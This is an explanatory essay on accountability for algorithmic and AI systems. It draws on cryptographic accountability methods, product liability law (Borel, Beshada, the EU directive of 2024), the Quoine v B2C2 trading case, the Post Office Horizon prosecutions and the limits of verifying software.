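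Automatic punishment can still leave some people with an incentive to break the rules. Suppose the chance of being caught is 30 per cent, and that a file is worth 10 to four employees in five but 15 to the fifth, who knows a better buyer. The average gain is 11 and the average penalty is 12, so the violation is automatically punished on average across the staff. But the employee with the better buyer knows when she decides that she can expect to gain 3. Feigenbaum and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish their definition from incentive compatibility, the economists' term for a system in which nobody gains by breaking the rules. A model that includes only typical people leaves her out, however much she stands to gain.

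One advantage of the model is that people can remain anonymous. Lampson suggested that strangers who send email could attach a promise, certified by a company such as Amazon, to give a dollar to charity if the recipient considers the message spam. The sender would pay for spam without the recipient learning who sent it.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, apply the tools of security research to the organisation that runs a system. They want the organisation to be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that it decided every case by the same rule, fixed in advance. Publishing the program doesn't prove this, because a refused loan applicant can still wonder whether the lender used that program in her case. Publishing every applicant's data as well would violate their privacy.

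The method relies on two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code. The owner can later reveal the file with an "opening key", and nobody can find a different file and key that match the same code. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. For example, a sales contractor could prove that she has paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices.

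The lender could use them as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, it computes a commitment to its program and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When someone applies, it runs the program and computes one commitment to her data and another to the decision.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the program in the first commitment, applied to the data in the second, gives the decision in the third.
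4. The applicant, or anyone else, checks the proof and sees whether the lender used the same program commitment for all applicants.
5. If there is a dispute, a court can order the lender to open the commitments and compare the contents with what it published.

Without the proof, a lender could publish a meaningless code that it can never open, and the court would discover this only in the last step.

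Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order and selects from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favours friends of the US government, which may expose winners to reprisals at home. In the 2012 lottery, the department announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

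Publishing the lottery program would not end the suspicion, because nobody could use it to reproduce the official result. The program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so it picks different winners every time it runs. Kroll and colleagues propose computing all the random numbers from a single starting value, called a seed. To stop officials from choosing a seed that gives the winners they want, the department could combine numbers drawn at a public ceremony with a secret number it had committed to beforehand and something unique to each application. It would publish commitments to the software and the applications, and then prove that running the software on those applications produces the announced list.

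The proof would show that the committed program ran, but not that the program follows the immigration statute, so an auditor would still have to read the code. If the department had committed to the faulty program of 2012, the proof would have confirmed that this program produced the faulty list. Kroll and colleagues note that officials could also add invented applicants and give a winning place to whomever they liked. Research on electronic voting offers ways to prevent this, but they are not simple. Procedural regularity also does not make a rule good policy, since a lottery that excluded a country for no good reason could pass every check.

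Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes described a flaw in Kroll's original protocol that let an applicant falsely accuse the authority of cheating. They changed the protocol so that both sides sign their messages, and proved that anyone, such as a journalist, who has the public log and the applicant's claim can then work out who lied.

The lender could commit to its network's 48,200 weights and prove that it used the same ones for every applicant, without knowing what the network has learned. This is because procedural regularity requires the lender to know only which program it ran. Kroll and colleagues describe an extension that also tests how the program behaves. The lender's software could compute each decision a second time with the applicant's sex reversed, and the lender could prove that the result stayed the same. The proof would cover only people who had applied, and it would not show why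 an applicant was refused.

### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum predicted that people would find it harder to hold anyone accountable as computers took over more tasks. Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisit the four barriers she described:

- **Many hands.** So many people and companies contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose mistake caused the harm.
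- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors in software as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which cannot bear moral blame, and stop looking for a responsible person.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights in their software while their licence terms deny responsibility for what it does.

The European rocket Ariane 5 became a well-known case of many hands. On 4 June 1996, it veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its navigation software, which came from the older Ariane 4, tried to store a value related to the rocket's sideways speed in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit, and the navigation computer shut down. The backup computer, which ran the same software, had just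 failed in the same way. The main flight computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer and partly because they believed the other three would stay within safe limits. Partners at several contractual levels had made this choice together, but the board found no justification for it in the source code. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for the navigation system. The supplier had followed its specification, which required the computer to stop if it detected an error, even though the calculation that failed did nothing useful after lift-off. The board could reconstruct the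 failure almost to the millisecond, but it could not trace it to one person's decision.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises all four barriers. Different teams may define the task and choose the data, select the type of model, train and test it, and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a large general-purpose model that another company trained. If that model causes harm in a special use, its original maker can say that nobody should have used it that way, and the later developer can say that it received no warning. Cooper and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can address, for example by auditing each stage separately.

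Machine learning changes the barrier of bugs more. A programmer who types "more than" instead of "at least" has made a mistake, but when a learned model misclassifies someone, its developers can plausibly say that all statistical models make errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer and is right 94 per cent of the time in tests. If it is as accurate in hospitals, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error. If it does worse, they can say it has a bug. Either way, they can tell the patient that nobody is at fault. But people decided that 94 per cent was good enough to use the system, and a forum can ask them to justify that decision.

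Developers can also use chance as an excuse. Models of the same type can behave differently if they are trained on the same data in a different order, and one study found surprisingly large differences in how well such models detected tumours. A developer could blame a missed tumour on randomness, even though someone chose which of the possible models to use. Companies can blame users too, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

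Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for a related reason: it suggests that the algorithm must answer for what it does, when only its developers, owners and operators can. The objection applies more to the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper than to their method, which requires the operator to make the commitments and open them in court. Cooper and colleagues don't regard the barriers to accountability as permanent. Researchers came to expect developers to look for discrimination by learned models and correct it, though they could have dismissed it as another unavoidable error.

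### What a verdict leaves out

Most of the formal definitions take a policy, a protocol or a committed program as given and concern whether someone departed from it. In Bovens's account, a forum can also question the rule, and the actor can explain why it acted as it did.

A log can prove that the doctor opened another practice's files, and a program can compute that she alone caused the access. But whether she should be punished depends on whether there was an emergency, and she needs a chance to say so. Künnemann, Garg and Backes describe a similar hospital system that preserves the evidence and leaves the doctor to justify herself later, outside the protocol. They state that their notion of accountability differs from legal blame, which also requires intent and foreseeability. The difference matters when makers don't know how their machines behave, because tracing a harm to a company's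 model establishes a cause but not whether the company could have foreseen the harm.

Automatic punishment departs furthest from the legal meaning, since the false bidder in the auction never has to explain herself and nobody judges her. In their 2020 survey, Feigenbaum and colleagues discuss the objection that this is only deterrence, because accountability requires an exchange between the person who answers and the person who asks. They reply that they care more about which techniques work than about the word. That is reasonable for an engineer, but if a legislator requires "accountability" and gets automatic penalties, the person penalized gets no hearing. A hearing is also of little use without evidence, as the Post Office branch operators found. A tamper-evident log that both sides could read would have helped them more than another forum.

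### Agents that give accounts

Some researchers want to build the missing exchange into software. In earlier work, Baldoni and colleagues treated an account as a sequence of events that one program reports to another. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) consider this too limited for agents that belong to different organisations and have different goals and rules. They ask what an AI agent would need in order to give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result.

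In one account, accountability is a three-phase process taken from research on public administration. The agent first reports what it did, then answers questions and defends itself, and finally receives a judgment. The judgment can include a penalty, compensation, a correction or a new rule to prevent a repetition. The agent has to prepare for this before anyone asks, so it would choose plans it can defend and, while working, decide what to record.

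In their fictional example, robots and drones from several countries help after an earthquake. A robot brings supplies hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it didn't take the direct route. It replies that another robot was in the way, and that robot confirms that it was carrying out an urgent rescue. The detour led to an obstacle not on the map. When the operator asks why the first robot didn't request a new map, it cites a rule that allows requests only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and postpones the drones' maintenance so that they can map more often. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician first.

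This is much closer to Bovens's account of accountability than a computed verdict is, because the participants ask questions, give reasons and change a bad rule, and the human operator has to answer as well. But the robots in the story have access to their own rules and report them accurately. The first robot can cite the one-day limit because somebody wrote it down, and the operator can fix the problem by changing one number. If a learned model had chosen the route, there might be no rule to cite or change, and the operator would need some way to check whether the robot's explanation was true.

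The story also leaves out the makers of the machines. A mapping drone crashes in cold weather because its battery check ignored temperature. The check probably had this flaw because the drone came from a warm country. The operator sends a better check to all the drones, but nobody asks the manufacturer why it left temperature out.

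## What does the law assume that a maker knows?

If the drone in that story had fallen on someone, a court might have asked what its manufacturer knew, or should have known, about batteries in cold weather. Some legal rules apply only to a person who actually knew of a danger or a mistake. Others rely on constructive knowledge, meaning that courts treat people as knowing what they should have known. A few rules apply regardless of what anyone knew.

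In Britain, product liability, the law on harm from defective goods, rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act assumes that the maker knows much more than the consumer about how a product works. Under it, injured consumers don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in its consultation *Product liability* that the Act was meant to help consumers where there is such a gap in knowledge.

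These rules mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so a refused loan falls outside them. Suppose instead that a company sells an insulin pump in which a learned model chooses each dose. The pump works well for almost everyone, but it gives a dangerous overdose to patients who have both a fever and an unusually slow pulse. The company never tested that combination and learns of the overdoses only when a patient collapses.

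### The manufacturer as expert

American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. The best-known statement of this rule comes from *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed two lung diseases from the dust. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and that courts will presume it knows of them. The manufacturer must also test its products, and the more dangerous they may be, the more research it must do. There was evidence that none of the manufacturers had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

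The pump company therefore can't defend itself by proving that none of its engineers had read the medical literature on slow pulses. It also can't defend itself by saying that it ran no test with a feverish patient, if an expert would have run one. In both cases a court compares what the company knew with what a competent company would have found out. The rule still concerns carelessness, so the company is not liable if it shows that it did everything an expert would have done.

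In the 1960s and 1970s, most American states adopted strict liability for defective products. Courts then needed a way to decide whether a design was defective without asking whether the manufacturer had been careless. Two law professors, John Wade and Page Keeton, proposed similar answers, which lawyers now call the Wade-Keeton test. Under this test, the court assumes the seller knew about the danger and considers whether a reasonable seller with that knowledge would still have sold the product in that form.

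The Supreme Court of Oregon used the test in *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), after an industrial sander threw a sheet of fibreboard back at the worker feeding it. The court explained that strict liability amounts to giving the seller constructive knowledge of the product's condition, so it no longer mattered whether the manufacturer had foreseen that the machine might do this. For the pump, the court would assume that the company knew about the overdose. Hardly any reasonable company would have sold the pump unchanged if it had known, so the pump is defective.

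### Dangers that nobody could have known

The Wade-Keeton test leaves open what knowledge the court should assume the manufacturer had. In Keeton's version, the court weighs the danger as science understands it at the time of the trial. A manufacturer could be liable for a danger that no scientist had suspected when it sold the product. Wade later argued against extending liability that far.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases, and the families of workers who had died, sued several manufacturers, which replied that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. New Jersey's highest court refused to let them use this defence, even if it was true. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability for unknown dangers gives them a motive to invest in research. It also wanted to spare juries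 a confusing argument about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

The court also reasoned that what scientists can know about a product at a given time depends partly on how much its manufacturers have spent on safety research. An industry that spends little can keep its own dangers unknowable, and the court thought it unfair to excuse the industry for that. This reasoning applies well beyond asbestos.

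Two years later, the same court retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child in the early 1960s. The court held that a manufacturer's duty to warn depends on what it knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it distributed the drug. It kept the expert standard, and it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been reasonably available, since a manufacturer is better placed to know this than a patient. The court did not overrule *Beshada* but restricted it to its own facts, and it did not explain very convincingly why asbestos was different.

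Most American courts now take a position close to *Feldman*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the rules in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement isn't law, but courts often follow it. This one treats a product as defective in design if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and as defective in its warnings if reasonable warnings could have done so. The commentary adds that sellers must carry out reasonable tests and that courts should treat them as knowing what those tests would have revealed.

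Foreseeability doesn't matter when a single item departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. The manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. The rule works because a court can compare the bottle with its design. It would also cover a pump whose copy of the model had become corrupted. It is hard to apply to the overdose, because every pump's model has the same weights and nobody wrote down what dose the model should give to each patient. The injured patient would probably have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective, which would require showing that the risk was foreseeable.

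The result may then depend on how specifically the court describes the risk. Anyone who sells a learned model can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, so a court that accepts this general description will find the risk foreseeable in nearly every case. Hardly anyone could have named fever with a slow pulse in advance, so if the court insists on that specific description, it has to decide whether reasonable testing would have included the combination.

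### The most advanced knowledge in the world

European countries adopted strict liability together through a 1985 directive, an EU law that tells member states what their national laws must achieve. The directive included the development-risk defence, which let a producer avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation did not enable anyone to discover the defect.

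The British version, in the 1987 Act, was worded differently. The producer had to show that, given the state of scientific knowledge, "a producer of products of the same description" could not be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission thought this too generous to producers. If all the makers of insulin pumps neglected the same test, each could argue that nobody in the business would have found the problem. The Commission took the United Kingdom to the Court of Justice.

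In its 1997 judgment in case C-300/95, the court held that the test is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, rather than the practices and safety standards of the industry. Courts presume that the producer had this knowledge, whether or not it actually did. The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. A European producer could hardly be expected to know of it. But Tesauro also thought that a single scientist's warning could defeat the defence, even if most experts disagreed.

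The Commission still lost, because the British wording could be read in line with the directive and the Commission had cited no British judgment that read it otherwise.

The 2001 English case *A v National Blood Authority* shows how little the defence may cover. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of that time no test could show which bags were infected. The High Court held that the defence did not apply, because it protects producers from liability for unknown dangers, and this danger was known even though nobody could find it in a particular bag.

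A court could reason in the same way about the pump. Everyone in the field knows that learned models make unexpected errors, so the company could not call the danger unknown merely because it could not tell which patients the model would harm. The company could reply that infected blood is a specific danger, whereas "the model may be wrong" is not. It might also argue that nobody could have tried every combination of symptoms. The patient's lawyers would answer that anyone could have discovered this overdose by entering a fever and a slow pulse, which takes a second. The Court of Justice's test concerns whether the defect was discoverable, and it was written for cases where science lacked the necessary knowledge. It gives little guidance where a simple check would have revealed the defect but nobody knew which check to run.

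### Software under the new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products launched on that day under neither regime.

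The new directive expressly treats software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud services, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Bare source code is not a product, and the directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or lost data that they did not use professionally.

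A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition doesn't mention what the manufacturer knew, but that knowledge becomes relevant in the rules on evidence and in the defences.

Under Article 9, if the injured patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must order the pump company to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form. The order would cover the training data, the test results and the weights, but not an explanation that the company never had.

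Article 10 covers part of that gap with presumptions, which are conclusions a court must draw unless the company disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose | The pump was defective |
| The patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
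| The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use | The pump was defective |
| The pump was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for complex technology matters most for learned models. The patient can win without showing why the model's dose was too high, if she shows that a defect was likely. To rebut the presumption, the company would have to explain its model well enough to show that something else caused her collapse. If neither side can explain the dose, the company pays, whereas under the ordinary burden of proof the unexplained dose would have counted against the patient.

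The directive also requires courts, when judging whether a product is defective, to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Under the 1985 rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence remains, but a manufacturer can no longer use it for a defect that comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the pump keeps adjusting its model to each patient and learns to behave dangerously in its second year, the company can't escape liability by showing that the pump was safe when sold.

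The development-risk defence also survives, but it now covers a longer period. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when the product went on the market or "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose the company sells the pump in 2027 and can update it at any time. In 2029 researchers publish a method that would have exposed the overdose, and a patient collapses in 2030. On the most natural reading the defence fails, because the company could have discovered the defect and corrected it before the patient collapsed. A maker that can still update its model therefore has to keep up with new knowledge that could reveal defects in it.

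Member states may remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets states keep such laws if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may introduce new ones only for specific categories of products and in the public interest.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a law implementing the directive, while ten other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, had published drafts. Matheson wrote on 4 December that the Irish government had promised to meet the deadline but had not yet published a draft. A directive binds governments, and an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts may have to interpret the old national law to fit the new rules as far as its wording allows.

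The directive does not apply in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland has to implement it. The Law Commission opened its consultation on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals resemble the European rules, including strict liability for software and AI systems, and would keep the development-risk defence. For cases in which a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, the Commission suggests giving the defendant a choice that the directive lacks. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the defendant could accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent, or take on the burden of disproving it. A company that can't explain its own model might well prefer the first option. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year.

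### The trades at ten bitcoin

In contract law, a court sometimes has to decide what a person knew when they made an agreement. This is hard when two computers made the agreement and no person was aware of it at the time. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was by far the biggest trader on it. Its trading program placed orders based on prices from other exchanges, which kept the market supplied. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between Ethereum and Bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because someone had switched off the alert for such failures.

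The number of existing orders fell over the next six days. Around midnight on 19 April, so few remained that the exchange's software classified two customers who had borrowed Ethereum as unable to cover their loans. It automatically began to buy Ethereum for them at the best price on offer.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. A director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the software and had foreseen that there might sometimes be too few orders. To keep the program from failing, he set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of Ethereum, which he called a deep price. The market rate that week was about 0.04 bitcoin. The two customers' accounts "bought" some 309 units of Ethereum for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin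 in its account.

The trial judge counted seven trades, and the majority on appeal counted thirteen. Boonen saw them the next morning and sent Quoine an email at 6.15 headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's conditions under which filled orders were irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known about it and behaved unconscionably. Either way, the court had to examine somebody's knowledge, but no one at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were over.

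The trial judge, Simon Thorley, considered what the programmer knew. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* (2019) quotes his comparison of the software to a kitchen blender and his finding that such programs "have no mind of their own". Someone who turns on a blender decides at that moment what it will do, whereas the programmer decides what trading software will do, perhaps long before it trades.

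Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and that it could do only what it was programmed to do. They therefore asked whether Boonen, the programmer, had written the deep price when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They would also have taken into account anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

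On the evidence, the answer was no. Boonen started with a much higher fallback price and lowered it twice for legitimate reasons. He wanted to keep his software running and to protect his firm if something strange happened. He knew that the orders might run out but had not seriously considered that anyone would accept his fallback price. To foresee the trades, he would have had to predict a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's passwords. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

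The majority assumed that the programmer had some purpose behind each output, which a court can discover by questioning him, without assuming that he knows everything his program will do. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that it was unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", and that it was enough to ask whether Boonen had a type of mistake in mind.

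Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority had left out the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, which courts normally consider first. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen's email showed. Nobody had yet relied on the trades in a way that would make it unfair to reverse them, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel them.

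The majority called this kind of test artificial. It reasoned that both sides had chosen to trade through algorithms without a right to review the results, and that a court should not add that right afterwards. This is a fair argument because markets need certainty, and B2C2 might have sold the bitcoin on within seconds. It is weaker for trades at 250 times the market price, which hardly any trader would have agreed to accept in advance. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) drew the lesson that exchanges should write better terms.

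### Looking for a programmer's purpose in a learned model

A lawyer asked Boonen why he chose the number 10. If B2C2 had instead used a neural network trained on millions of past trades, and the network had offered Ethereum at 10 bitcoin when the orders ran out, the lawyer would have had no one to ask. Boonen might have chosen the data and the training program, but he would have had no reason for that price and no intention about who might accept it.

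On the majority's test, B2C2 would then win more easily than it did, because a firm whose programmer never thought about the price cannot have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it. A firm would therefore be more likely to keep a windfall if it understood its model less. A court could limit this through constructive knowledge, by finding that a competent developer would have tested the model on an empty market. But under Singapore's rules, constructive knowledge helps the mistaken trader only if there was also unconscionable conduct, which is hard to find in someone who had no idea what the model would do.

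The majority in *Quoine* used "deterministic" for two properties that happened to go together in B2C2's program: giving the same output for the same input, and doing only what a programmer had decided. A network with frozen weights can have the first property without the second. The lender's network gives an applicant an estimate of 0.07 however often the lender runs it, yet nobody decided that she should get 0.07. If courts apply *Quoine* to every program that gives the same output for the same input, they will look for a purpose that no programmer had.

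Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) likewise separates rule-based systems from machine learning. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, built this difference into a draft statement on AI. According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement On Liability For AI*, the group defined AI as technology that can generate outputs nobody determined or programmed in advance. Under that definition, *Quoine* did not involve AI. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce nevertheless concluded that English judges can handle AI by extending existing rules step by step.

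Mance's approach would carry over to learned models with little change, because it doesn't depend on the programmer. A court would need to know the market price and the price of the trade, but not how the network arrived at its offer. However, the approach works only for mistakes that any trader would recognise. If a network sold at 10 per cent above the market, no one could tell from the price alone whether anything had gone wrong.

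### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly when its output is used as evidence. This presumption, which helped the Post Office in its cases against its branch operators, was first applied to mechanical instruments. For example, a driver accused of running a red light could not demand proof that the traffic signal was working unless he had some reason to doubt it.

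Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record they relied on. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement impractical for complex systems and accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from mistakes in entering data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000, and the old presumption that a machine was working properly applied to computers again.

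The Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches at about that time. More than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were eventually convicted on the basis of its figures, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon. Their expert could suggest faults that might have caused the shortfall, but he lacked the records to show that one had.

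Horizon's errors were neither obvious nor caused by bad typing. A branch operator could see that a sum didn't add up but had no way to find out why. Staff at Fujitsu, the company that supplied and maintained the system, knew of many faults. In 2019, in the branch operators' group action, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating Horizon's figures as correct and leaving the accused to explain them. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

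The presumption was not the only cause, because the Post Office also broke its duty as a prosecutor to disclose material that could help the defence. If it had handed over the log of known errors, some defendants could have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption let the Post Office bring case after case without first establishing that its system was reliable, and it left the defendants, who knew least about the software, to find the faults.

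Reform has been slow, and by the end of 2025 Parliament had not replaced the presumption. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed to the Ministry of Justice that anyone who relies on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and how its operator manages them. If the records raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. The ministry ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. It wanted to exclude routine material, such as text messages and breath-test readings, from any change so that defendants could not delay ordinary trials with speculative challenges.

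A learned model would make the presumption harder to apply, because it is unclear what "working properly" means for a program without a specification. A prosecutor relying on a face-matching model could truthfully say that the computer was in order even when the model had identified the wrong person. The court would need to know how often the model is wrong about faces like the defendant's, but the presumption lets the prosecutor leave out that evidence.

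### Which rules need a maker who knows

These rules place the cost of a maker's ignorance on different people:

| Rule | Knowledge that counts | If the maker did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake at common law, as in *Quoine* | What the programmer actually knew | The contract stands |
| Disclosure under the 2024 directive | What the maker has on file | It has nothing more to disclose, but the court may presume a defect |
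| *Borel*, *Feldman* and the Third Restatement on design and warnings | What an expert would have found out | It is liable if an expert would have known |
| Development-risk defence | The most advanced accessible knowledge | It is liable unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Wade-Keeton test, as in *Beshada* | The danger itself, even if nobody could have known it | It is liable |
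| American rule on manufacturing defects | None | It is liable |
| Mance's dissent in *Quoine* | What a reasonable trader would have seen afterwards | The contract can be cancelled if the error was obvious |
| Presumption that computers work | None | The other side has to find the fault |

The rules that require actual knowledge are the most favourable to a maker that doesn't understand its model, and they give it no reason to learn more. *Beshada* and the rule on manufacturing defects make the maker's ignorance irrelevant. The presumption about computers also applies regardless of what the maker knows, but it has the opposite effect because it protects whoever relies on the machine.

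Most product cases fall under the rules on constructive knowledge. A court applying them to the pump must decide what competent testing would have revealed. An expert witness can usually answer that question when the product is a drug or a sander. For software, the answer depends on how much anyone can learn about a program by testing it.

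## What can programmers know about ordinary software?

In the traditional view, programmers can know a great deal about a program because people decide what it should do before anyone writes it. They write a specification, programmers write code to meet it, and someone checks the code against the specification. The lender's credit department and its programmer worked this way.

Much of what lawyers and computer scientists expect from transparency and accountability depends on this picture. Demanding source code makes sense if a reader can work out from it what the program does. Judging that a participant broke a protocol's rules requires that somebody wrote those rules down. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues start from the premise that technologists "can and do verify, for themselves" that software works according to a known design. But they warn that without strong evidence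 of correctness, even a program's author cannot reliably claim that it will follow a given policy. Such evidence is harder to get than the traditional picture suggests.

### Correct according to what?

In *Algorithms and The Law*, slides for lawyers, Desai uses the example of sorting numbers in ascending order. A program that shuffles 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1 at random will sometimes get the order right, but it is not a correct sorting program. Another program sorts these five numbers properly but crashes if a number occurs twice. It never returns a wrong answer, but it is still incorrect because the specification requires an answer for every list.

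A specification may be a formal text that a computer can process, or only an idea in a programmer's head. Laws are seldom precise enough to serve as specifications, often because legislators wanted room for interpretation. Before anyone can check a lending program against a ban on discrimination, someone has to decide which differences between which applicants count as discrimination.

Programmers also make a program easier to check as they write it. They divide it into modules, test each one separately, and run the tests again after every change. They add assertions, which are statements that should always be true, and the program stops if one is false. For example, the lender's program could stop if the monthly repayments were a negative number. Stopping is not always safe, because other systems may depend on the program, and the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its navigation computers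 shut down in flight.

A large program may contain errors even if each component was written carefully. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the program has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

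### Reading the code

Kroll and colleagues distinguish between examining a program's code without running it (static methods) and running the program and looking at the results (dynamic methods).

The Heartbleed flaw shows how much people can miss when they read code. It was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short text and stating the text's length. The other computer sent the text back, but the code did not check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was some 64,000 characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

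Anyone could read this code, and a reviewer had approved it. The mistake was common, yet it went unnoticed for two years, until April 2014. Kroll and colleagues add that the best commercial tools for finding this type of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what the tools' designers had expected.

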